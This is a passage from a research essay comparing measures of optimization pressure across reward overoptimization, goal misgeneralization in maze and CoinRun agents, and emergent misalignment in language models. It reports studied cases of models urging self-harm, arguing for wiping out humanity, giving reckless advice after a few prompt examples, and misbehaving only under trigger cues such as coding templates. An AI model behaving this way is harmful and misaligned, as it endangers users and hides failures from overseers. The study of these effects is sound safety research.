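| Number of examples | 100,000 levels, with an average of 2,000 timesteps on each | High |
| KL divergence | Up to 270 nats over 100 timesteps | High, if counted from a random policy |
| Parameter distance | Not reported | Unknown |
| Proxy reward gained | Most of the 10 points available | High |

This is a high-pressure case on every measure with a score. Parameter distance would be easy to compute from saved checkpoints but hard to interpret, because the agent started from random weights and the distance would include changes to the weights that serve the critic, which learned a different wrong goal.

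### KL divergence from a random policy

The KL figure is an estimate. A newly initialised network usually gives every action about the same probability, and CoinRun agents have 15 actions, so each starts at about 1/15. If the trained policy always takes the same action in a given state, its KL divergence from the starting policy in that state is ln 15, or 2.7 nats. More generally, it is

KL per timestep = ln 15 − H,

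where H is the entropy of the trained policy's choice. The divergence of a whole episode is the sum of these values, averaged over the episodes that the trained policy produces. The game's own probabilities don't contribute, because they are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio. A deterministic policy would therefore be about 270 nats from the start over 100 timesteps.

This is an upper limit, because Langosco and colleagues gave the agent a small bonus for entropy, which discourages fully deterministic play. If the entropy H averaged 1 nat, the figure would be about 170 nats. Training software commonly logs entropy, so researchers could measure H instead of assuming a value.

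The assumed episode length matters even more. In an episode that Langosco and colleagues illustrate, the agent reaches the wall after about 35 timesteps, which would give at most 95 nats. An agent stuck against the wall with the coin behind it keeps playing until the level times out, which took 1,000 timesteps in the 2023 replication and would allow up to 2,700 nats. The same policy can therefore score far higher on the test levels than on the training levels, only because missing the coin makes the episode longer.

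Much of this KL also has nothing to do with reward. Armstrong and colleagues used a simple, untrained rule as a baseline, which chooses between three of the 15 actions. If it chooses evenly, its KL from a uniformly random policy is ln 5, or 1.6 nats, at each timestep, and 161 nats over 100 timesteps.

Conversely, a policy could earn full reward with very little KL. Suppose a random policy gets the coin once in every 1,000 attempts at a level. A policy that reproduced only those successful attempts, in the same proportions, would always get the coin, and its KL from the random policy would be only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. It would waste time and make pointless jumps, as the successful attempts did. The trained agent's KL is much higher mainly because the agent acts more consistently than the reward requires.

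Comparing the 270 nats directly with the 10 nats of a best-of-n run with n = 60,000 would be misleading, because the best-of-n figure starts from a language model that can already write. A random policy that chooses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has an entropy of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats per token. If pretraining reduces this to about 0.7 nats, the pretrained model is already about 10.1 nats per token from random, or roughly 2,000 nats over a 200-token reply, none of which the best-of-n figure includes.

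| | CoinRun agent, 100 timesteps | Language model, 200-token reply |
|---|---|---|
| KL from a random policy | Up to 270 nats | About 2,000 nats before any best-of-n |
| KL from the usual starting policy | Up to 270 nats | Up to 10 nats from best-of-n |

The language model has moved much further than the agent if we measure from a random policy, but much less if we measure from the usual starting policies.

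### Choosing a starting point

An agent trained from random weights has no sensible earlier behaviour from which to measure optimization pressure. We could instead count from the first checkpoint at which it reliably finishes the training levels, which would leave out the pressure needed to learn the game. If the agent already ran past misplaced coins at that checkpoint, it would have learned the wrong goal with no more pressure than it needed to become competent. Langosco and colleagues plot the agent's return during training but don't identify when it acquired the wrong goal, so we can't score it this way.

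A more recent experiment used agents that did behave sensibly earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Twelve agents trained on one object for 3 million timesteps. The other 96 then trained on a second object for another 3 million. They tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which object the agent reached first.

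The agents had fairly consistent preferences, even though they had never had to choose between two rewarding objects in a training maze. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Agents trained in two stages still valued features of the first object, even ones the second object lacked.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the value of the current object's features until the object is valuable enough. In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn and an object needs a total value of 1. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. If the next object is a red ring, it starts at 0.5 because it is red, and training splits the missing 0.5 equally between red and ring.

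| Feature or object | After the red cross | After the red ring |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Cross | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ring | 0 | 0.25 |
| Red cross | 1 | 1.25 |
| Red ring | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent ends up preferring the red cross to the red ring, although its latest training rewarded only the ring. More training on the ring wouldn't change this, because the ring already has enough value.

Two agents can therefore go through the same second stage and end up with different goals. If we count timesteps from the start of that stage, both have undergone the same pressure. Brown and Young also found that their model predicted preferences less well when it ignored the first stage, but ignoring only the order of the stages made little difference. They trained just one agent for each sequence of objects, so the results for individual agents may be partly due to chance.

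The goal a language model appears to learn in fine-tuning may also depend on its pretraining, which studies usually don't count when they measure optimization pressure.

### Agents with equal budgets

We can avoid most of these problems by comparing agents that trained for the same length of time but on different levels. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, increasing the share of training levels that had the coin in a random place. Randomizing the coin's place in just 2% of levels made the agents far more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped further. They give a default budget of 200 million timesteps and no separate budget for this series, so the agents presumably all trained for the same length of time.

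The proxy reward gained can't explain the difference either. The agent in the 2023 replication missed the coin in about 41% of levels with randomly placed coins. If such an agent trained with randomly placed coins in 2% of its levels, it would lose at most 0.02 × 41%, or about 0.8%, of the available reward by missing them. An agent that learned to go for the coin would therefore gain at most about 0.08 points more, out of 10.

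This is good evidence that the diversity of the training data, not the amount of optimization pressure, explains why these agents learned different goals. Other experiments support this conclusion.

- Shah and colleagues spread the coin evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere in a level. The budgets in this experiment had the same limit but weren't strictly equal, because the researchers kept each agent's best checkpoint from up to 500,000 updates.
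- In another game, Shah and colleagues rewarded agents for collecting apples and penalised them when monsters caught them. The agents could pick up shields for protection. Agents that trained on episodes of 25 timesteps almost always had monsters around, and in longer tests they went on collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Agents that trained on episodes of 100 timesteps mostly switched to apples. Both groups trained for at least 3 billion timesteps, by which point their performance had levelled off.
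- Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained agents for 75 million timesteps to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. The larger the region in which the cheese could appear, the better the agents coped with cheese elsewhere. For a second group, the researchers replaced the reward in the last third of training with one based on GPT-4's judgements of runs in mazes with the cheese anywhere. With the same number of timesteps, this group did better for seven of the region sizes and about as well for three.

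Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic comparison in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the right and wrong goals called for different behaviour, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Within each game, all agents trained for the same number of timesteps. Agents learned the wrong goal in two of the games unless the share was about 10%, but 1% was enough to prevent this in the third. The 2% that worked well in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

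They also tested methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train it on those levels more often. An agent with the wrong goal does badly on the levels that distinguish the two goals, so these levels usually become more common in its training. In the game with cheese in the corner, all of these methods produced the right goal at a share of 1%, where ordinary training of the same length had failed.

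### What more training can and can't correct

Pressure isn't irrelevant, however. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result that connects it to the share of distinguishing levels. Suppose that the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and that these levels make up a share α of training. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can do perfectly on all the other levels and lose at most 1 on each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most α. If training only guarantees a policy within ε of the best possible average, it may therefore produce the wrong goal whenever

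α ≤ ε.

More optimization makes ε smaller, so fewer distinguishing levels are needed to rule out the wrong goal. But if there are no such levels (α = 0), as in the original CoinRun training, more optimization can't rule it out. The theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible and doesn't estimate how likely it is. In the experiments, training for substantially longer made agents slightly more robust in one of the games.

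Stopping the CoinRun agent's training early would probably have made it less competent without giving it a better goal. In overoptimization, by contrast, more optimization pressure eventually makes the outcome worse.

Very little extra training can improve an agent's performance if it contains the right information. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm to derive two possible reward functions from the original training and 50 unrewarded test levels. A person could then indicate which was right. After another 100,000 timesteps with that reward, 0.05% of the original budget, the agent's coin rate rose from 59.13% to 71.70%. Some of the gain may have come from training on the new kind of level, which the original agent had never done.

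Results from intermediate stages of training are rare, but Shah and colleagues give one clear example. Their agent earned a point for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. It began by acting at random, learned to cut trees quickly, and soon cut down nearly all of them. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave enough standing for the forest to recover. An observer who stopped the run at its first peak in reward would have found an agent with the wrong goal, which further training would have corrected.

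The longer training helped because the agent experienced trees becoming scarce and then growing back. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the regrowth rate to zero once no trees were left. The agent still cut down every tree, and after that it could learn nothing from further training.

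## Scoring language models misaligned by narrow data

A language model fine-tuned on bad examples has a step count but no reward, and a model that only reads bad examples in its prompt has neither. Both can show emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* recounts that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical, legal and financial advice.

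Most studies of misalignment from narrow data measure it in much the same way. Researchers ask the model open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and a second model (the judge) scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude gibberish.

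### Sixteen examples in a prompt

In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) put 16 questions with bad answers into the prompts of 11 models from four families, then asked the models questions on other topics. In one version, the bad answers gave risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. In another, they were common misconceptions, and the researchers removed any that could directly cause harm. Some models showed no effect. In the rest, the rate of misaligned answers ranged from about 1% to 24%.

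| Model | After harmful advice | After harmless falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0% | 0% |

Without any examples, the judge flagged only one answer, in which Gemini 3 Pro suggested ways to keep a neighbour off a lawn. The researchers read it and found the suggestions unfriendly but legal.

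Two examples were enough to produce some misaligned answers from Gemini 3 Pro. In one case, the prompt included the claims that red angers bulls and that people use only a small percentage of their brains. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested gambling one's savings at a casino. The rate of misaligned answers rose as the researchers added examples, up to the maximum of 32 they tried.

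Without training, the number of examples is the only input measure above zero here, and it doesn't order the cases by their effect. Afonin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Betley and colleagues put up to 256 examples of insecure code in GPT-4o's prompt and found no emergent misalignment. Misalignment therefore appeared in one model after two harmless falsehoods, but not in another after 256 examples of insecure code.

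That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data, but Afonin and colleagues also report a cleaner one. They gave four Gemini and Qwen models 64 examples from each of four datasets. Insecure code misaligned none of the models, while each of the three kinds of bad advice misaligned at least one. They suspect the format is responsible, because a prompt full of code looks nothing like an ordinary question. For example, Qwen3 Max answered a request for help with a hangover by writing a web application.

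The content of the examples matters as much as their number. For Gemini 3 Pro, conspiracy theories gave a rate of 32.6% and logical falsehoods only 3.1%. When half the examples were false and half true, the rate was 1.6%. Replacing the true examples with false ones doubled the number of false examples and raised the rate to 24.2%, about 15 times as high.

A short instruction can have a similarly large effect. Adding "Prioritize Safety" to the prompt reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate of misaligned answers from 24.2% to 1.2%, while telling it to prioritise the context raised the rate to 41.2%. The second instruction made no real difference to Grok 4. Afonin and colleagues take this as support for their explanation that the examples create a conflict between giving safe answers and continuing the pattern in the prompt. In 67% of the reasoning traces they examined from misaligned answers, the model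 mentioned harm, danger or recklessness.

### The same text in a different frame

If the model is continuing a pattern, its misalignment should depend on whether the bad answers look like a pattern to continue. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested this on Gemini 3.1 Pro by changing only how they presented eight harmful answers. The misalignment rate was about 30 percentage points higher for financial advice, and 32 points higher for sports, when the answers appeared as demonstrations of how the assistant replies than when they appeared as documents to consult. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap was positive in all ten sets of examples they drew for each topic, and it remained when they dropped every question related to money, physical risk, medicine or crime.

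They then varied the presentation further, again with identical financial advice.

| Presentation | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| A log of the assistant's earlier replies | 3.9% |
| The log, with an instruction to continue in the same style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

Harmful text was still necessary to produce misaligned answers. In a separate test with safe documents of matched length, the instruction to continue produced none.

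All four rows have the same number of examples and nearly the same number of tokens, yet the rate ranges from 0% to 68%. The last two rows also don't seem to involve optimization pressure in any ordinary sense, because the prompt asks the model to behave like the bad examples and it does. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that instruction-following would predict this result. The gap between demonstrations and documents is more interesting for misgeneralization, because in those cases nobody told the model to carry the recklessness over to other subjects.

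The effect also depends heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues found no gap in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. When told to continue, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the bad financial advice appeared as its own earlier replies, but less than 2% of the time if a software tool had returned the same text. For Gemini, the gap in finance was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. Afonin and colleagues instead saw a steady rise with harmless falsehoods, so adding examples does not always increase misalignment, even within one family of models.

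### A lower bound on KL

KL divergence applies to prompted models as well as trained ones. The starting policy is the model answering a question without the examples in its prompt, and the new policy is the same model answering it with them. None of the papers above reports this KL, but a misalignment rate is enough to calculate a lower bound on it.

Sort all possible responses into two classes, misaligned and other. The KL between two policies is then the sum of two parts. One part comes from how often each policy gives a response of each class, and the other from differences in the responses within a class. The second part can't be negative, so the first is a lower bound. If the share of misaligned responses rises from p₀ to p₁,

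KL ≥ p₁ log (p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) log ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

For a rise from 0.1% to 24%, this gives

0.24 × log 240 + 0.76 × log (0.76/0.999) ≈ 1.1 nats.

The starting rate matters a good deal, and it is the less certain of the two numbers.

| Starting rate | Least KL for a rise to 24% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.56 nats |
| 0.1% | 1.11 nats |
| 0.01% | 1.66 nats |

If researchers collect 480 answers without examples (ten for each of 48 questions) and none is misaligned, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, they would need around 30,000 answers.

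By the usual formula, best-of-7 sampling has a KL of 1.09 nats. A policy could therefore go from almost never giving misaligned answers to giving them a quarter of the time with no more KL than that. This is very little by the standards of the overoptimization experiments, which might suggest that emergent misalignment needs hardly any optimization pressure.

The bound doesn't support that conclusion, because the true KL may be much larger. The two are equal only if the examples change nothing except the proportion of misaligned answers, and in practice they also change other things, such as length. One user told Gemini 3 Pro that he planned to try second-hand scuba gear in the ocean without training, and asked what could go wrong. Given short false answers as examples, the model replied in four words that nothing bad would happen. A chat model normally answers such a question at length.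 If it gives a reply that short once in 1,000 times, and the examples make it do so every time, the change in length alone accounts for 6.9 nats. The bound can therefore rule out a KL below half a nat, but it can't show that the KL was low.

The published rates are averages over many questions. The bound still holds for the average KL over those questions, but uneven rates make the real figure higher. For example, if the starting rate is 0.1% and a model ends up giving misaligned answers to one question 48% of the time and to another never, its average rate is 24%. The bound calculated from that average is 1.11 nats, but calculating it for each question and then averaging gives 1.31 nats.

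The other is the coherence filter. If researchers discard incoherent answers before calculating the rate, 24% of the remaining answers is a smaller share of all answers. If a fifth of all answers were incoherent, for example, the misaligned share of the total would be 19.2%, and the bound would fall to 0.84 nats. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping incoherent answers in the total and counting them as not misaligned. When they dropped the coherence requirement, the gap between demonstrations and documents grew from 30.0 to 34.4 points in finance and from 31.6 to 33.4 points in sports.

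A model that has started to give incoherent answers has changed, so discarding those answers discards evidence of the change. Counting them as a third class adds a term to the sum, which can raise the bound but cannot lower it.

### Fine-tuning with equal budgets

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad answers from four domains. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples with the same learning rate and a batch size of 16, or about 338 gradient steps. Before training, 0.08% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned and 1.08% were incoherent.

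| Training data | Misaligned | Incoherent | Least KL, two classes | Least KL, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 19.0% | 0.12 nats | 0.51 nats |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 11.2% | 0.91 nats | 1.10 nats |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 22.7% | 1.24 nats | 1.81 nats |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 19.4% | 1.30 nats | 1.76 nats |

The third class quadruples the bound for insecure code, where most of the visible change was incoherence. It also puts legal advice ahead of security advice. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between rows mean little.

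All four runs had the same optimization pressure, whether measured in steps or in examples, but their misalignment rates differ by a factor of more than six. Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model on good answers from the same domains. The misalignment rate was 0% after good medical advice, 0.3% or less after good legal or security advice, and 1.3% after secure code. A third of the misalignment measured after training on insecure code might therefore come from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

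*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* includes this sort of control in a benchmark of eight open models and 13 datasets of bad examples. Twelve of the datasets have a benign version with the same prompts but good answers, and each benign run uses the same settings and random seed as its harmful counterpart. The benign runs produced almost no misalignment, so the number of steps, the prompts and the format are not enough to explain the misalignment in the harmful runs.

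Matched controls equalise what goes into training, but not how far the model moves from its starting policy. A well-behaved model assigns lower probability to bad advice than to good advice, so bad examples produce a higher training loss, and the harmful run probably ends up further from the starting policy in KL. The controls are strong evidence that the content of the answers causes the misalignment, but they don't show whether the content matters partly because it makes the model move further.

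The step counts in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) support the same conclusion. Haseeb and Tahir trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 337 steps on risky financial advice, 337 on extreme sports and 397 on bad medical advice. The misalignment rates were 34.5%, 27.3% and 26.8%, so the longest run had the lowest rate. Their learning rate was a tenth of the one Kaczér and colleagues used, which would typically change the weights much less, yet their misalignment rates were if anything higher. The two studies used different models, questions and judges, and Haseeb and Tahir required a coherence score of at least 70, so the comparison shows little more than that a count of about 340 steps is not very informative by itself.

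### Misalignment as the training loss falls

Within one model and one dataset, the fall in training loss tracks misalignment much better. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the loss on narrow training data with alignment scores on unrelated questions, mostly in 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. In most cases, misalignment grew roughly logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuation, so each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment.

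They also tested whether the learning-rate schedule affected misalignment. They trained the same model on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the learning rate to try to push the model into a different solution. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss but a clearly better alignment score. The differences they found shrank as they asked more questions, roughly as expected from sampling noise. So at a given loss, the model was about equally misaligned whichever schedule they used.

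This is the closest result in the emergent misalignment literature to the curves of Gao and colleagues, but it has a different shape. The misalignment rate climbs gradually from close to zero, with no peak to mark the onset of failure, so locating the onset requires choosing a rate that counts as failure. Failure begins early if the cutoff is 1% and may never begin if it is 20%.

Some researchers have looked inside the network for a natural onset of misalignment, marked by a sudden turn in the direction an adapter's weights are moving. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw such a turn at around step 200 in one phase of training but not in later phases, and it did not consistently coincide with misaligned behaviour.

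Loss has limits as a common scale. The logarithmic pattern holds within a given combination of model and data, and in some of the runs by Zhang and colleagues, the loss dropped quickly and then barely changed. They also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. Evidently a model can become less aligned even as it lowers its loss on upvoted answers, perhaps because it is forgetting its safety training.

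### Penalising KL during fine-tuning

The bounds above show how far a misaligned model must have moved. A more direct test is to stop the model from moving and see whether it still becomes misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the KL divergence from the original model. They measured this KL on the training data, so the penalty did not directly restrain the model's answers to other questions.

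The table gives the results for two of their datasets. "Broad" is the misalignment rate on general questions, and "narrow" is the rate on new questions from the training domain.

| λ | Medical, broad | Medical, narrow | Code, broad | Code, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% | 4.0% | 51.6% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% | 0.5% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.4% | 25.7% |
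| 0.3 | 0% | 6.6% | 0.04% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0.04% | 5.7% |

At λ = 0.1, the penalty removed about nine-tenths of the broad misalignment in all four domains. It also interfered with what the fine-tuning was meant to teach, and at λ = 0.3 the model learned little of the narrow behaviour. That behaviour is itself bad, but Kaczér and colleagues use it to test whether a customer could still teach a model something it wouldn't normally do. A middle range of λ reduces the broad misalignment and leaves the narrow behaviour intact. Setting λ = 0.03 cut broad misalignment by 87% for insecure code, with almost no loss of the narrow behaviour, but only by half for medical advice.

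The penalty had mixed effects on harmless tasks. In one, the model had to simplify arithmetic expressions in which plus and times had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 0% to 30%, but with the penalty at λ = 0.1 it stayed at 0%. A model learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, also started from 0% but did slightly better with the penalty (44.6%) than without it (41.6%). One possible reason for the difference is that the Faroese answers are phrases copied from a passage in the prompt, to which the original model may have assigned a reasonably high probability, whereas the swapped arithmetic contradicts what it predicted with high confidence.

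We should expect a KL budget to do some harm to benign tasks, because KL doesn't depend on whether a behaviour is harmful. If the budget is too small for misaligned answers to rise from 0.1% to 24%, it is also too small for any other equally rare kind of answer to do so on the same prompts.

The experiment gives mixed evidence for the claim of low pressure. A tight enough KL penalty prevented nearly all broad misalignment, so limits on optimization can work against it. But λ sets the penalty per nat rather than the number of nats, so the results don't establish whether the limit that worked was tighter or looser than one that would prevent overoptimization. The protection also may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment spreads again after a small amount of training without the penalty. They credit the same group with finding that broad misalignment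 needs a smaller weight change than narrow misalignment.

### Realignment and response length

A small amount of good data might repair a model misaligned by a small amount of bad data. Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on alternating batches of risky and safe financial advice. Misalignment jumped during the risky phase, collapsed within 40 safe examples, and did not return during a second round of risky advice. At first, the repair seemed permanent and seemed to take far fewer examples than the misalignment had.

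The safe answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues rewrote them to match the risky answers in length, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the realigned model again. They conclude that misalignment and realignment are both brittle and depend on superficial features of the data. Their evidence is stronger for realignment, because they reproduced emergent misalignment. They used only one model and mainly one dataset.

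Length affects both KL and how much a model learns from each example, so an experiment that doesn't match lengths can show a large shift in KL or behaviour that has little to do with alignment.

### Misalignment that ordinary questions miss

A model that seems realigned may also be misaligned only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. They then made the same questions resemble the training data by adding a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. With this prompt, 25.0% of answers were misaligned when 90% of the data was insecure code, and 22.3% when only 20% was.

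Subtler cues can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which contained fish and a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing. Further training on good data didn't reliably remove the problem. Even after 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, models trained on insecure code could look aligned on the standard questions and still respond badly to prompts with coding cues. Rao and colleagues measured realignment on eight ordinary questions, so some of the quick recovery they saw before matching lengths could have been limited to prompts without such cues.

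These results make it hard to trust any single misalignment rate or a KL derived from it. Suppose the rate before training was 0.1% both with and without the coding prompt. A rise to 0.4% on ordinary questions implies a KL of at least 0.003 nats, and a rise to 25% with the coding prompt implies at least 1.17 nats. These figures differ by a factor of more than 400 for the same model after the same training, because KL depends on which prompts it is averaged over.

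## How the ranking of cases changes with the measure, and what studies leave out

The table below compares the five cases. Each cell gives the total pressure in runs that showed the failure. A figure is "reported" if the paper states or plots it and "calculable" if it follows from the paper's settings. "Only bounded" means we know only an upper or a lower limit. "Not reported" means neither the paper nor its appendix gives the figure. The row for narrow fine-tuning uses the runs by Kaczér and colleagues, and the row for in-context examples uses those by Afonin and colleagues.

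| Case | Gradient steps | Examples | KL divergence | Parameter distance | Proxy reward gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n overoptimization | Zero by construction | Zero by construction | Calculable: up to 10 nats | Zero by construction | Reported, in graphs |
| Reinforcement-learning overoptimization | Reported, in graphs | Not reported | Reported, in graphs | Not reported | Reported, in graphs |
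| CoinRun | Calculable: 73,000 to 293,000 | Reported: 100,000 levels | Only bounded: at most 270 nats per 100 timesteps | Not reported | Reported, in graphs |
| Narrow fine-tuning | Calculable: 338 | Reported: 5,400 | Only bounded: at least 0.5 to 1.8 nats | Not reported | No reward |
| In-context examples | Zero by construction | Reported: 2 to 32 | Only bounded: at least 1.1 nats | Zero by construction | No reward |

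The parameter distance column has the fewest values, with only two. Both are zeros that follow from the method, and no paper gives a distance for a model it trained. The bound for in-context examples assumes that 0.1% of answers were misaligned without the examples and 24% with them.

### Where the order changes

| Measure | Order, from lowest to highest | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | Best-of-n and in-context examples (tied), narrow fine-tuning, CoinRun | Reinforcement learning, except that it is above zero |
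| Examples | Best-of-n, in-context examples, narrow fine-tuning, CoinRun | Reinforcement learning |
| KL divergence | Best-of-n, reinforcement learning | The other three |
| Parameter distance | Best-of-n and in-context examples (tied), then the rest | The order of the rest |
| Proxy reward gained | CoinRun gains most of what is available | How the two kinds of overoptimization compare with it |

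In-context misalignment and best-of-n overoptimization tie for lowest on training steps and parameter distance, because neither involves training. They differ in the number of examples used, since a prompt with two bad answers contains two examples and best-of-n sampling uses none.

Best-of-n ranks last by number of training examples because it needs none, but at n = 60,000 it ranks above narrow fine-tuning if each scored response counts as an example. The reward model then scores 60,000 responses to every prompt, while narrow fine-tuning used 5,400 examples in the whole run.

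In-context misalignment could also rank above best-of-n when measured by KL, although nobody has shown that it does. In the earlier scuba example, the change in length alone could account for 6.9 nats, which best-of-n sampling reaches only at an n of about 2,700. A case with zero steps and zero weight change could therefore have a higher KL than a best-of-n policy that has already overoptimized.

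CoinRun ranks at or near the top on steps, examples and reward, and probably has a high KL too if we count from a random policy. But its rank partly reflects a default training budget, which Langosco and colleagues used unless they stated otherwise, so most of the games in their paper would rank the same. These figures measure how much pressure the researchers applied, and the wrong goal may have appeared much earlier. Similarly, the 338 steps of narrow fine-tuning are just one pass through the dataset. Only the in-context experiments come close to finding the minimum pressure needed, with Gemini 3 Pro giving misaligned answers after two examples.

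### An absolute cut-off or a relative one

We could call pressure low if it falls below a fixed cut-off, such as 10 nats, which a developer can write into a training script without running an experiment first. But in the curves fitted by Gao and colleagues, the onset of overoptimization depends on the method. When α/β is 3, it comes at 2.25 nats for best-of-n and at about 55 nats for reinforcement learning. A best-of-n policy at 8 nats would therefore count as low-pressure, even though it has lost more than three-quarters of its peak gain in gold reward. A policy trained by reinforcement learning would count as high-pressure at 20 nats, even though its gold reward was still rising.

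The alternative is to compare the pressure at which a wrong goal appears with the onset of overoptimization, in the same model and with the same training method:

onset ratio = pressure when the wrong goal appears / pressure when the gold reward peaks.

A ratio below 1 means that pressure is low and that a developer who sets a limit at the peak would not prevent the wrong goal.

Using a ratio also removes some arbitrary choices, such as picking a number for the threshold, but we still have to choose a measure. If we use √KL instead of KL, a ratio of 0.25 becomes 0.5, which is still below 1. Any rescaling that keeps larger values larger and applies equally to both runs will leave the ratio on the same side of 1. Switching from KL to steps can move it to the other side, because the two runs can accumulate KL at different rates.

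The ratio's denominator depends on how good the proxy is. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Against a proxy that poor, the gold reward may peak almost immediately, and any wrong goal would then seem to need high pressure by comparison. A researcher who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the proxy. The fairest choice is the reward model that a developer would actually use, and reporting the ratio for several reward models would be better still.

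The peak is also hard to locate. On the best-of-n curve, a policy at a fraction x of the peak distance gets 1 − (1 − x)² of the peak gold reward, which is 99% at either 90% or 110% of the distance. Since KL is the square of the distance, any KL between 81% and 121% of the true onset gives nearly the same gold reward, and noise in the scores could put the apparent peak anywhere in that range. An onset ratio would therefore have to be far below 1, such as 0.1 rather than 0.9, to be evidence of low pressure.

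Finally, the optimization method has to be able to produce both failures. Best-of-n sampling with a correct reward can't produce goal misgeneralization, because the reward still determines which answer is chosen in each new situation and the policy has learned nothing that could generalize badly. With prompting, researchers would have to create the overoptimization themselves. They could put answers that score highest on a flawed proxy into a prompt, then add more and see when the gold reward starts to fall.

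None of the five papers that supply the cases measures both failures in one set-up. Kaczér and colleagues come closest, since they used both narrow fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the fine-tuned models had 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the one trained by reinforcement learning had 3 billion. Its reward came from a judge model that scored maths answers for format and correctness. The average reward rose from 6.49 to 8.95 out of 9.5 and accuracy rose from 66% to 91%, so there was no peak in accuracy to use for comparison.

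### What five papers report

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* says that differences in datasets, models and fine-tuning settings make studies of emergent misalignment hard to compare. Better reporting would solve part of this problem, because readers who know the settings can work out some of the measures. The next table shows what five papers report in their text. Three of them (Langosco et al., Kaczér et al. and Zhang et al.) also link to code, which may supply some of the missing settings.

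| | Gao and colleagues | Langosco and colleagues | Afonin and colleagues | Kaczér and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Described, not public | Random weights | Named models, used through an API | Named, public | Named, public |
| KL | Yes, with direction, on instruction prompts | Not in paper | Only a bound, from misalignment rates | Penalty on training data, no values | Not in main text |
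| Gradient steps | In graphs | Calculable, with two answers | None taken | Calculable | About 300 in the schedule tests |
| Batch size | In appendix | Inconsistent | Doesn't apply | 16 | Refers to settings of Betley and colleagues |
| Learning rate | In appendix | 0.0005 | Doesn't apply | 0.0001, falling linearly | 0.00001 and 0.00003 |
| Unique examples | 90,000 comparisons for the proxy; policy prompts not in paper | 100,000 levels | 2 to 32 | 5,400 | Datasets named, sizes not in main text |
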